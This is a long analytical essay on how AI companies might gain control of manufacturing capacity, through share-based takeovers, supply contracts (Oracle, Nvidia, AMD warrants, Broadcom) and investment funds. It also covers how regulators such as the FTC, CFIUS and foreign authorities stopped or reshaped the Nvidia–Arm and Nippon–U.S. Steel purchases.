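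At a conference on 17 November, Bezos said Prometheus is building software that designs physical products, which he calls an "artificial general engineer". He denied that the company plans to make humanoid robots. He said the software can design a valve, a radio device or an analogue chip in 12 hours, work that would take 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. Blue Origin, his rocket company, is testing it on two projects. Prometheus had about 250 employees in November, far too few to run a large manufacturer, though a fund that bought one could keep its existing managers.

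Prometheus has a manufacturer under the same leadership, Blue Origin, that will try its products without a takeover, much as SpaceX has Tesla. If the software works there, Prometheus could also sell it to manufacturers that Bezos doesn't own. Buying manufacturers through a fund would make sense mainly if their owners were slow to adopt the software, or if Bezos wanted all the resulting profit rather than just a fee. Neither reason requires a quick purchase, which may help explain why none is publicly known.

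On the day the Tesla talks ended, Blue Origin announced it had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation above $140 billion. Primack lists OpenAI among the investors, so OpenAI has bought part of a company with factories. But the new investors together put in only about 7% of Blue Origin's value, so OpenAI's stake must be smaller than that. The stake gives OpenAI a share of any profits but nothing close to formal control.

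### Who could refuse

| Target | Payment | Outcome | Physical assets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $250bn in SpaceX shares | completed February 2026 | data centres |
| Cursor | $60bn in SpaceX shares | completed August 2026 | very few |
| Tesla | SpaceX shares, ratio never agreed | talks ended December 2026 | car and battery plants |
| Core Scientific | $9bn in CoreWeave shares | voted down October 2025 | data centres |
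| Manufacturers, through the Bezos fund | $100bn in cash, sought | no known purchase | none so far |

xAI and Cursor were both private. Their owners had no daily market price to compare with the offer, and a small group could settle the matter. Tesla and Core Scientific had public shareholders who could look up what their shares would fetch without a deal. Most large manufacturers in the United States are public too, and Ford has a family with special votes besides, so an AI company that wanted factories would usually face the harder kind of seller.

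Public shareholders may still accept such offers, as Mannesmann's did once the price was high enough. Tesla is nearly as large as SpaceX, so a 20% premium for it would be an enormous sum, but SpaceX could offer twice Ford's market value by issuing only about 5% more shares. Four share deals, three of them involving Musk, are also too few to say how often such offers succeed.

A buyer may have a cheaper option than raising its offer. After the vote, CoreWeave (2025) announced that its partnership with Core Scientific would continue, so it could keep using the data centres it had failed to buy.

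## OpenAI and its suppliers: capacity by contract instead of ownership

CoreWeave lost its bid for Core Scientific and went on renting the same data centres. OpenAI has also expanded mostly by renting computing from other companies. It has no chip factories, but its promises to buy have led its suppliers to borrow, build and order equipment on a huge scale. If a company can direct investment this way, it may not need to buy a manufacturer.

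### Stargate and Oracle

In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Its partners were the Japanese investor SoftBank, the cloud-computing company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. The $500 billion was a target that no builder or chipmaker could legally enforce, and the firm commitments came later in separate contracts.

*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) puts OpenAI's contract with Oracle at $300 billion over five years. Oracle rents or builds the sites, fills them with chips and charges OpenAI for the computing. The bill averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue, which Deutscher put at $50 billion at the end of September 2026.

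Oracle has to spend most of the money before OpenAI pays it back. In November Oracle announced that the contract was fully funded after a $20 billion raise, and dismissed in advance any press report that disagreed (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This presumably means that Oracle has the money to build, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can pay. Oracle had already told its investors that its spending on AI data centres might never pay off, ServerNews reported in July (*Oracle признала, что может прогореть на ИИ ЦОД*, 2026).

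Some of this capacity is already in use. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra and ran it for users on an Oracle cluster of more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Goes Live on Oracle Cloud at Gigawatt Scale* (2026). AI companies measure data centres by their power because it limits how many chips they can run. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and networking, such a cluster draws about 0.2 gigawatts. OpenAI's other agreements are for several gigawatts each, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

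### Nvidia: a smaller investment and a larger order

In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. Such a letter records what two companies hope to agree on, and usually neither can enforce its main terms.

Nvidia's shares rose 4% on the news, but more than two months later there was still no final agreement. Nvidia warned in its quarterly accounts that there was "no assurance" that any investment would be completed (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the talks had broken down by the end of January 2026, after some people inside Nvidia raised concerns. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100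 billion "was never a commitment" (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Nvidia cut its planned investment in OpenAI by 70%, but OpenAI's planned deployment of Nvidia systems still grew by a fifth. In August 2026 Huang said that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of these systems by 2030, counting those already running, and might go to 16. Nvidia expected about $600 billion of revenue from the 12 gigawatts, according to 每经网's *英伟达：OpenAI承诺2030年前部署约12吉瓦英伟达AI算力* (2026).

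Nvidia is also supporting OpenAI at a site in Pike County, Ohio. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026) reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion of borrowing. By August the figure had fallen to at most $105 billion, for the first phase only, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia also invested $1.5 billion in the developer, SB Energy, according to Lilly's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (2026).

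OpenAI's agreement covers up to about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, but the first phase is 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option on the rest. The first 0.8 gigawatts should come into use by 2028. Nvidia secured the land, the power and the building shells, and OpenAI will be the tenant.

The Ohio deal suggests that a high valuation alone does not give a company control of industry. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion a few months earlier, yet the project still relied on another company's credit. Nvidia takes in far more cash than OpenAI.

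### The AMD warrants

OpenAI's deal to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, also gave it the right to buy shares in AMD. When the two companies signed the purchase agreement on 5 October 2025, AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy new shares at a fixed price. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI may buy up to 160 million shares at one cent each until 5 October 2030. All of them would cost $1.6 million, and OpenAI can give up a few thousand of the shares instead of paying cash.

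OpenAI has to earn the shares in stages, called tranches. The first vests once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the last only when purchases reach six gigawatts. Each tranche also requires AMD's share price to reach a set level, rising to $600 for the last one. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use its right to the shares. If AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it, OpenAI loses every share it has not fully earned.

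AMD kept the size of each tranche secret. If there were six equal tranches, one for each gigawatt, OpenAI could buy 26.7 million shares for about $267,000 after the first gigawatt. Those shares would be worth $12.9 billion at $484 each, AMD's closing price on 3 November 2026.

Only the first gigawatt is a binding purchase, but investors reacted to the whole plan. AMD's shares rose more than 23% on the day of the announcement, according to w.media's *OpenAI to deploy 6GW of AMD GPUs*. ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* puts AMD's share count at 1.62 billion. The shares had closed at about $165 the Friday before, so the rise added about $61 billion to AMD's market value. At the new price, all 160 million warrant shares were worth about $32 billion.

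AMD could give OpenAI shares for almost nothing and still leave its existing shareholders better off, at least on paper, because OpenAI's promise to buy chips raised the value of AMD's shares. If OpenAI used the whole warrant, AMD's share count would rise by about 10%, so the deal had to make the company about 10% more valuable for existing shareholders to break even. An order for six gigawatts of chips would add greatly to AMD's revenue, which analysts had expected to be about $33 billion for all of 2025. OpenAI's choice also signaled to other buyers that AMD's chips could do the work.

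At the November 2026 price, the 160 million AMD shares were worth $77 billion, more than Ford would cost at a 30% premium. But OpenAI doesn't have them yet. None had vested or become exercisable by 26 September, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). AMD had just begun shipping the MI450, and its *AAI 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to start using the first racks in the fourth quarter.

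The $1.1 billion in that headline is a non-cash charge AMD took in the third quarter for this warrant and a similar one it gave Meta. Colliander (2026) explains in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* that AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, so their recorded cost rises with its share price.

OpenAI and AMD agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes, which is a fair description of it. The size of the discount is uncertain because it depends on AMD's share price and on what OpenAI pays for the chips. If AMD's shares reach $600, the full warrant will be worth $96 billion. Meta's deal, also for up to six gigawatts, is worth up to $60 billion over five years, according to a Reuters figure cited by Colliander. If OpenAI pays about the same, the shares will be worth more than it pays for the chips. At Nvidia's figure of $50 billion a gigawatt, OpenAI would pay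 $300 billion and the discount would be about a third, though that figure may cover more equipment.

OpenAI can earn the shares without buying the chips itself, because purchases by approved third parties also count. In November, TensorWave, a small cloud company, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered computing for six years (Dina, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, 2026). The companies haven't disclosed whether this counts towards the six gigawatts, according to *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). If it does, OpenAI will earn AMD shares for chips that TensorWave buys.

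### Announced capacity and working capacity

Broadcom, which helps other companies develop their own chips, announced an agreement with OpenAI a week after AMD did. OpenAI would design the chips, and Broadcom would help develop them and supply 10 gigawatts of equipment between late 2026 and the end of 2029. For the equipment, they had signed a term sheet, an outline of a contract still to come.

| Agreement | Announced size | How firm | In use by late 2026 |
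|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300bn over five years | contract | includes a cluster of over 100,000 chips |
| Nvidia | 10 GW, later about 12 GW | letter of intent in 2025; "committed" in 2026, according to Nvidia | part of the 12 GW |
| AMD | 6 GW | first 1 GW binding | first racks due in the fourth quarter |
| Broadcom | 10 GW | term sheet in October 2025 | first equipment due from late 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | up to 8 GW | first phase 4.25 GW | none; 0.8 GW due by 2028 |
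| TensorWave | 0.457 GW | six-year agreement | none; first capacity due in 2027 |

Adding the rows up would count some capacity and spending twice. The Ohio site will use Nvidia systems, so it is probably part of Nvidia's 12 gigawatts, and Oracle's bill to OpenAI includes the cost of the Nvidia chips that Oracle buys. Planned capacity can also be far larger than what is running. TensorWave runs 35 megawatts today and plans to run more than 450 by early 2028, a thirteenfold increase in little over a year.

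### Money that comes back to the supplier

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, meaning that a supplier gives its customer money or shares and gets some of the value back as sales. Nvidia pays $30 billion for OpenAI shares, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle pays Nvidia for chips. AMD subsidizes OpenAI with its own shares, which OpenAI could sell to pay for more chips. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost through dilution. Colliander also cites the chipmaker Cerebras, which gave OpenAI warrants against a $20 billion commitment, and AMD's promise to invest in Anthropic, another of its customers.

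A supplier's sales may make demand look stronger than it is, and its losses may come all at once. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia would lose a customer, its stake would fall in value, and it might have to fulfil its promises in Ohio. Telecoms-equipment makers lent heavily to their customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when those customers failed.

Circular financing appears to explain only part of the demand. Nvidia's $30 billion is 5% of the revenue it expects from OpenAI by 2030, and adding all of its support in Ohio brings that to about 22%. Users, other investors or lenders have to supply the rest. Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, thinks AMD's incentives explain some of its sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia matters more.

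By July 2026 OpenAI had promised $665 billion for chips and data centres, about 13 years of revenue at the September rate. It was spending more than it earned well before most of those bills came due. In the first half of 2025 it took in about $4.3 billion and burned $2.5 billion of cash, according to media reports cited by ARY News. Revenue has since grown almost sixfold, but the contracts make sense only if it keeps growing quickly. Otherwise OpenAI will have to keep raising money from investors or ask its suppliers for easier terms.

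### What the customer can and cannot do

OpenAI has more influence over its suppliers than an ordinary customer does. OpenAI says it shares technical expertise with AMD to shape both companies' product plans. The two are adapting AMD's software to Triton, OpenAI's programming language for AI chips. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in 2025 that AMD was planning several quarters ahead with OpenAI to ensure power and parts would be available (Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*). OpenAI designs the product it buys from Broadcom. An owner of either company would want much the same influence over its AI products.

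Buying AMD would cost about $794 billion at its early November share price, before any premium. If OpenAI paid in shares at its $1.25 trillion valuation, AMD's shareholders would own 39% of the combined company. OpenAI would still not own a chip factory, because AMD designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. Under the supply contract, OpenAI gets the same chips and only AMD issues shares.

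OpenAI can't change what TSMC makes without persuading AMD to place a different order and TSMC to accept it. The planned Ohio data centre is built around Nvidia's designs, so a tenant would presumably need Nvidia's consent to fill it with AMD or Broadcom chips. A tenant that stops paying can lose the use of the building, and since Nvidia secured the site, Nvidia could look for another tenant. An owner that runs short of money usually keeps its factory until creditors take legal action, and can sell it or borrow against it in the meantime.

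The warrant doesn't fill this gap. It gives OpenAI no votes or dividends until OpenAI buys the shares, and even all 160 million would be less than 9% of AMD. American law also discourages a company from collecting stakes like this in all its suppliers. If too much of the company's assets are securities of companies it doesn't control, it may have to register as an investment company and follow rules written for funds. Because of this risk, AMD and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could transfer its warrant or shares to other investors if its lawyers warn that this could happen.

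### Speed, and who can stop

Buying capacity by contract has been quick. AMD began shipping the MI450 within a year of signing with OpenAI, and in the third quarter its data-centre revenue nearly doubled to $8.5 billion. OpenAI did not have to win over AMD's shareholders or learn to run a chip company. Some of the speed came from good timing, since AMD was already developing the MI450 and wanted a large customer for it. A company would have to wait longer for something its supplier had never made.

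Each contract also leaves another company to decide whether to continue. In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer of a planned data centre in New Mexico a notice of force majeure, a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from its obligations. The cause was delays in getting energy to the site, according to *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026). ServerNews' *Oracle может начать платить за ЦОД, которого ещё нет* (2026) reported that Oracle wanted to postpone rent and loan payments on the data centre, which did not yet exist.

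Hoffman (2026), in *AI's financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes how such projects depend on loans, insurance policies and payments due at set milestones, so one missed step can cause losses for backers and insurers who were not responsible for it. Any of them may refuse to put in more money. Even if OpenAI owned all of Oracle, it might still have to wait for electricity, but it could decide which sites to finish first.

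A supplier can withdraw more easily before it has spent its money. Nvidia could drop a $100 billion plan in January because it had signed only a letter of intent. Oracle has already borrowed heavily to serve OpenAI. If it cut OpenAI off over a late payment, it would need another customer able to pay $60 billion a year, so it would probably give OpenAI more time. A large debtor can gain a good deal of power over its suppliers this way, as long as they expect it to pay in the end.

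## Arm and U.S. Steel: purchases stopped or reshaped by governments

A supply contract seldom needs a government's permission, but the purchase of a large company usually does. Governments stopped one such purchase and changed the terms of another, although in both cases the buyer had the money and the seller had agreed. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, a British processor designer, for $40 billion, but gave up seventeen months later after regulators objected. Nippon Steel, a Japanese steelmaker, agreed in 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. One American president blocked the purchase, and the next allowed it only after the companies gave him a veto over closing plants.

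### Nvidia's offer for Arm

Arm designs processors but does not make chips. It licenses the designs to other companies, which build them into their own chips and pay Arm a royalty on each one. Nearly every smartphone contains an Arm design.

SoftBank, later OpenAI's partner in Stargate, owned Arm together with one of its funds. On 13 September 2020 they agreed to sell all of it to Nvidia, according to SoftBank's *Termination of Agreement to Sell All Shares in Subsidiary Arm* (2022). Nvidia would pay $12 billion in cash and $21.5 billion in its own shares, 44.3 million of them. Most of the rest of the price was a bonus that depended on Arm's results. The sellers' consent was the easy part of the deal to get because Arm had no public shareholders to persuade.

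The agreement fixed the number of new shares Nvidia would issue, so the offer's value rose with Nvidia's share price without further diluting existing shareholders. Al Jazeera's *US sues to block Nvidia deal to buy British chipmaker Arm* (2021) reported a value of $75 billion by December 2021. If the shares account for the whole increase, their value had risen from $21.5 billion to about $56.5 billion.

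The extra $35 billion would have gone to SoftBank, which had already agreed to sell. It did not help persuade regulators, because merger law requires them to assess how a purchase would affect customers and competitors, whatever the seller receives. Nvidia's rising value may even have hurt its case, since it reflected the company's growing lead in AI chips.

### Control of something competitors need

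The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American agencies that review mergers, sued to block the purchase on 2 December 2021. Its commissioners voted unanimously to sue, according to *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (Rancour and Sunshine, 2021). The FTC's main concern was that the merger was "vertical", between a supplier and one of its customers. Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Sues NVIDIA to Block Arm Acquisition* describes Arm as a critical supplier to most of Nvidia's competitors as well.

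Some invented figures show why ownership would matter. Suppose an independent Arm withheld its best design from one of Nvidia's competitors, which then sold 20 fewer chips. At a royalty of $1 a chip, Arm would lose $20 and gain nothing. Now suppose Nvidia owns Arm, and a quarter of those 20 customers buy an Nvidia chip instead, at a profit of $50 each. The combined company loses $20 in royalties and gains $250. Withholding the design pays whenever

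*d* × *m* > *r*

where *d* is the fraction of the competitor's lost sales that go to Nvidia, *m* is Nvidia's profit on each of them and *r* is the royalty Arm gives up on each lost sale.

The FTC (2021) alleged that the combined company would have the means and the incentive to hold back competing technologies in this way. Arm's customers also tell it about products they are still planning, and the FTC feared that Nvidia would learn those plans.

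Nvidia promised to keep licensing Arm's designs to everyone. It had some reason to do so, because it was paying $40 billion for a business that depends on licensing. But such a promise is hard to enforce, because Nvidia could have technically kept it while giving competitors each new design a few months late.

No judge ruled on the FTC's argument, because Nvidia withdrew before the trial. The argument might have failed, since the Justice Department lost a similar case in 2018. It had tried to stop the phone company AT&T from buying Time Warner, by then long separated from AOL, because AT&T would control television channels that its competitors needed.

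### The reviews outside the United States

Wilson Sonsini noted that when the FTC sued, authorities in China, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were also examining the purchase. The British competition authority had found that the deal could harm competition in chips for data centres, cars and other products. In November 2021 the British government ordered a deeper investigation that also covered national security. Arm's owner was already Japanese, so foreign ownership alone can't explain the objection.

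The European Commission opened its own in-depth investigation on 27 October 2021, warning of higher prices, less choice and less innovation. It paused the investigation on 6 December to wait for more information, according to MergerLinks (2020), a database of deals. China's regulator had still not approved the purchase when Nvidia gave up. Chinese companies base many of their chips on Arm's designs, and an American owner would have been subject to any export rules the US government set.

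The buyer needs all of these authorities to approve. If six of them each had an 80% chance of approving and decided independently, the chance that all six would approve would be about 26%. The true chance would be higher because regulators talk to one another and often reach the same view, but each added country can only lower it.

On 8 February 2022, Nvidia and SoftBank ended their agreement for Nvidia to buy Arm, citing "significant regulatory challenges" (NVIDIA and SoftBank, 2022). SoftBank kept the $1.25 billion Nvidia had paid in advance, and Nvidia kept a 20-year licence to Arm's designs. Nvidia now sells its own Arm-based processors for data centres, so the licence gave it much of what it had wanted from the purchase.

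### A block and a reversal at U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel offered cash, so U.S. Steel's shareholders had no reason to worry about the value of Nippon's shares, and they approved the sale overwhelmingly. But the sale also had to go before the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. If CFIUS cannot resolve a risk, it can refer the purchase to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

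The president has much more freedom to block a foreign purchase than the FTC has to block a merger. The FTC has to convince a judge that the merger may substantially reduce competition, while the president can prohibit the purchase by order, and American law does not let the courts review his judgement of the security risk.

President Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on 3 January 2025, citing security, infrastructure and supply chains, according to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025). Japan is a close American ally, but the sale had become an election issue. S&P Global (2025) reported that all three presidential candidates in 2024 had opposed it. Nippon then discussed investing heavily without taking a majority stake. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the full purchase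 on 13 June. The companies completed it five days later, eighteen months after they had signed.

The president and the terms of the deal changed between January and June, while the buyer and the steelworks stayed the same. The companies did not publish the national security agreement, according to Fortune's *Nippon Steel’s takeover of U.S. Steel is done* (2025), but they summarised it and filed U.S. Steel's new charter.

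Nippon promised to invest about $11 billion in U.S. Steel by 2028, adding about 77% to the purchase price, which S&P Global gives as $14.2 billion. Nippon will own whatever the money builds, so the investment isn't a fee, but Nippon gave up the choice of whether to spend it. Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether Nippon offered the investment or the government asked for it.

U.S. Steel's chief executive and most of its directors must be American citizens. Three independent directors monitor compliance and report to both the board and the government. Nippon may not interfere if U.S. Steel asks for action against unfairly priced imports, even though Nippon makes steel abroad.

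### The golden share

U.S. Steel also issued the government a golden share, a single share that lets its holder veto particular decisions regardless of financial stake. European governments have often kept such shares in companies they privatised, but they are rare in the United States. This one pays no dividends, but its holder can appoint one director, and U.S. Steel needs the holder's consent for certain decisions. The table combines the accounts of Friedman and colleagues, S&P Global and The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*.

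| Decision that needs consent | Details |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling a plant | Granite City, Illinois, until 18 June 2027; all others until 18 June 2035; exceptions for temporary idling and natural disasters |
| Cutting the promised investment | about $11bn by 2028 |
| Moving production or jobs abroad | |
| Changing where the company gets raw materials and steel | material changes only, with some exceptions |
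| Buying a competing American business | material purchases only |
| Merging or restructuring U.S. Steel | |
| Changing the name, the Pittsburgh headquarters or the legal home in the United States | |

U.S. Steel must also keep its average spot price over any six months at or above 85% of a market index. At the June 2025 index price of $865 a ton, the floor would be about $735. An S&P Global analyst thought the floor would make little difference, because U.S. Steel sells much of its output at fixed or index-linked prices.

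The charter makes any action taken without the required consent void from the start. If Nippon sold a protected plant without that consent, the sale would have no legal effect.

While Donald Trump is president, he or someone he names must give the consent. After that, the power passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments rather than to later presidents (Associated Press, *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, 2025). In a letter of 20 November 2025, Trump (2025) gave the veto powers to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to U.S. Steel's board.

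Lawyers disagree about how new the terms are. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who reviewed foreign investments, told S&P Global that they resemble those CFIUS often imposes, such as keeping operations in the United States or appointing an approved director. But he knew of no earlier case in which CFIUS had required a company to spend money on new plant.

The closure rule would be the most troublesome for a buyer that wants to convert factories. An AI company that bought a car plant on these terms would still need permission to stop making cars there. The exception for temporary idling might cover a conversion, but a government that disliked the plan could dispute that.

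### Granite City

In early September 2025, less than three months after the takeover, U.S. Steel announced that its Granite City works would stop processing slabs. By 20 September it had reversed the decision. The White House said it had intervened "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority" (quoted in Transport Topics, 2025). The Wall Street Journal first reported this, according to *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025).

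The threat may not have been the only cause. The United Steelworkers (2025), the union at the plant, said it had challenged the company's claim that it couldn't supply the slabs, appealed to politicians and planned a rally of several hundred members. A local member of Congress also claimed some credit. Although Nippon owned every ordinary share of U.S. Steel, it could not carry out a routine decision about one plant against this opposition.

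The golden share has since complicated U.S. Steel's dealings with its workers. The company and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs were negotiating new union contracts in 2026, and Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) describes how the agreement with the government affected the talks at both companies. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the agreement put Trump in a difficult position. When a president has a say over plants and jobs, the union is likely to appeal to him and voters are likely to blame him. By late November the union's leaders were recommending a contract, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Reject the US Steel contract!* (2026), which urged workers to vote against it.

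### How often governments stop a purchase

The Arm and U.S. Steel cases are famous because they are unusual. American law requires companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of most large mergers and then wait, usually for 30 days. To investigate further, the agencies issue a "second request" for documents, which can take months to satisfy. The FTC and Justice Department's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* covers the year to September 2025, while the foreign-investment figures from CFIUS cover the calendar year.

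| | Merger review | Foreign-investment review |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 2,006 deals | 207 full notices, 140 short declarations |
| In-depth investigations | 41 | 114 |
| Cleared with changes or conditions | 12 | 15 |
| Stopped | 5 | 9 |

The merger agencies took action against 18 deals. Companies abandoned four of them, and a judge halted a fifth, between two makers of heart valves. In twelve others, the companies sold part of a business or accepted other changes, and one case had not yet gone to trial. So about one reported deal in 400 failed because of the agencies.

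CFIUS stopped a larger share of the purchases it reviewed. Presidents prohibited two, and the companies abandoned another seven because CFIUS found no acceptable way to remove the risk or because they refused its terms. These nine purchases made up 4% of the full notices. The rate per purchase is closer to 5%, because 37 of the notices were refiled after the companies withdrew earlier ones. Presidential decisions are much rarer, with nine from 2,263 notices between 2016 and 2025.

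CFIUS's report mentions one purchase that the companies filed in 2024 and a president prohibited in 2025. CFIUS then reviewed it again and settled it with an agreement. These details exactly match the U.S. Steel purchase, which the report does not name because the law keeps filings confidential.

These rates probably understate how much the law restrains buyers, because companies pay lawyers to tell them which purchases would fail, and most never propose those. Larger mergers are also more likely to be investigated. The American agencies issued second requests for only 2.1% of all the mergers they could have investigated in depth, but for 4 of the 19 worth more than $10 billion, a group that would include a purchase of Ford.

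The American agencies have also become easier to bargain with. *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, 2026) reports fewer second requests and challenges than the year before, and more settlements. The agencies might be more receptive now than in 2021 to Nvidia's promise to treat Arm's customers fairly.

### An American AI developer and Ford

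CFIUS reviews only foreign investment, so it normally couldn't review a purchase of Ford by OpenAI or Anthropic. Both have foreign shareholders, but a buyer counts as foreign only if foreigners control it. Paying in shares would slightly reduce those shareholders' influence. An investor with 10% of OpenAI would have 9.5% after OpenAI issued $63.2 billion of new shares to Ford's shareholders at the November valuation.

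Raising cash abroad for the purchase could change this. If a foreign government's investment fund supplied much of the money and received a board seat or a veto in return, CFIUS might well claim a right to review the fund's investment. Investors from the United Arab Emirates alone accounted for 18 full notices in 2025. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) explains that CFIUS's power to call in a transaction never expires, so companies that decide not to file take a lasting risk. Bezos's planned fund would face this problem if foreign investors gained control of it.

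Merger law would apply, but the agencies would struggle to find grounds to object. OpenAI makes no cars, so buying Ford would not remove a competitor. The agencies could adapt the argument they used against Nvidia and say that General Motors and Toyota need OpenAI's models for their cars and factories, and that OpenAI would favour Ford. That argument looks weak at present because several developers sell comparable models. General Motors would buy from another developer, and OpenAI would lose a customer without selling many more Fords. In the formula above, *d* would be close to zero.

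The argument gets stronger as the AI becomes more capable. If one developer had a system so far ahead that no manufacturer could compete without it, withholding it from Ford's competitors would be very profitable. Alexander's scenario involves such a system. So an AI developer would find it legally easier to buy a carmaker before it had a superintelligence than after, assuming the agencies understood what the developer had.

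A second carmaker would be much harder to buy than the first. If OpenAI owned Ford and then bid for General Motors, antitrust agencies would treat it as a merger of two carmakers. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume harm if the combined company has more than 30% of a market and the merger raises a measure of concentration by more than 100 points. The increase is twice the product of the two market shares. If Ford and General Motors each sold 35% of America's large pickups, which is close to their actual shares, the increase would be 2 × 35 × 35, or 2,450 points. An AI company that wanted many factories would do better to buy one manufacturer in each of several industries.

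Even when approval is easy, the buyer must wait for it and may not run the business in the meantime. Before one such waiting period ended, XCL and Verdun, two oil companies under common management, took over some daily operations of a company that Verdun was buying. The three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million. The maximum penalty is $53,088 a day, or about $19 million a year. A trillion-dollar developer in a hurry could ignore that sum, but the agencies can also ask a judge to halt the purchase.

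### Approvals abroad

Ford sells cars and runs factories in many countries, so other governments would also review its purchase. The European Commission reviews a merger if the companies' combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the European Union. A merger between Ford and a large AI developer would meet both thresholds. The Commission would consider much the same questions as the FTC and probably reach the same answers.

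China might have less influence than it had over Nvidia. Its main threshold for merger review requires at least two of the companies to have Chinese sales of 800 million yuan, about $110 million, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models there. But the Chinese regulator can also review smaller deals, and it has made American companies wait. Synopsys, which sells software for designing chips, bought the engineering-software company Ansys for $35 billion in 2025. The FTC settled its concerns in May, but the companies could not complete the purchase until China approved it in July.

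An American AI developer buying Ford would not face foreign-investment review in the United States, but it could in Germany and Britain, where Ford has plants. Those governments are less likely to object because Ford is already American. If one did, the buyer could offer to leave those plants out, and would then lose some factories but not the whole purchase.

### Defence work and power plants

When a buyer wants a military supplier, the Pentagon advises the merger agencies. Defence contracts, like Ford's union contract, normally stay in force when the company's shares change hands, but a company with classified work has to report a change of ownership. In January 2022 the FTC sued to stop the arms maker Lockheed Martin from buying Aerojet Rocketdyne, whose rocket engines Lockheed's competitors also needed for their missiles. Lockheed dropped the purchase five days after Nvidia gave up on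 buying Arm. An AI developer that already sold software to several arms makers could face the same objection if it bought one of them.

Electricity is the most tightly regulated of the things an AI company might want to buy. A buyer needs written consent from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take control of a company that holds an American nuclear plant's licence. Buying a utility generally requires approval from federal energy regulators, and often from the states the utility serves. These rules would not affect a bid for Ford, but they would slow an AI developer that also tried to buy its own power supply.

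A contract does not always avoid energy regulators. In November 2024 the federal energy commission rejected an amended agreement that would have let a Pennsylvania nuclear plant send more power directly to an Amazon data centre. Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, later arranged to send the power over the public grid instead.

### The government as a shareholder

The United States has also begun to buy stakes in manufacturers. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. If the market price were above $20, using that right would reduce the value of other shareholders' stakes, so it penalizes Intel for selling control of the factories. The government has also taken stakes in mining companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials.

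Ford has no comparable arrangement, and the government would have no obvious legal means of demanding a golden share from an American buyer, because the review that produced the U.S. Steel terms applies only to foreign buyers. The government would have to rely on delaying the purchase or withholding something else the buyer wanted.

Merger review already gives the government some room to seek unusual conditions from a buyer. When the advertising group Omnicom bought its competitor Interpublic for $13.5 billion, the FTC barred the combined company from coordinating to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. The FTC presented this condition as protecting competition, but few people would have predicted it from the companies' market shares. An AI developer depends on the government for export licences and public contracts, so it might agree to conditions that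 no court would have imposed.

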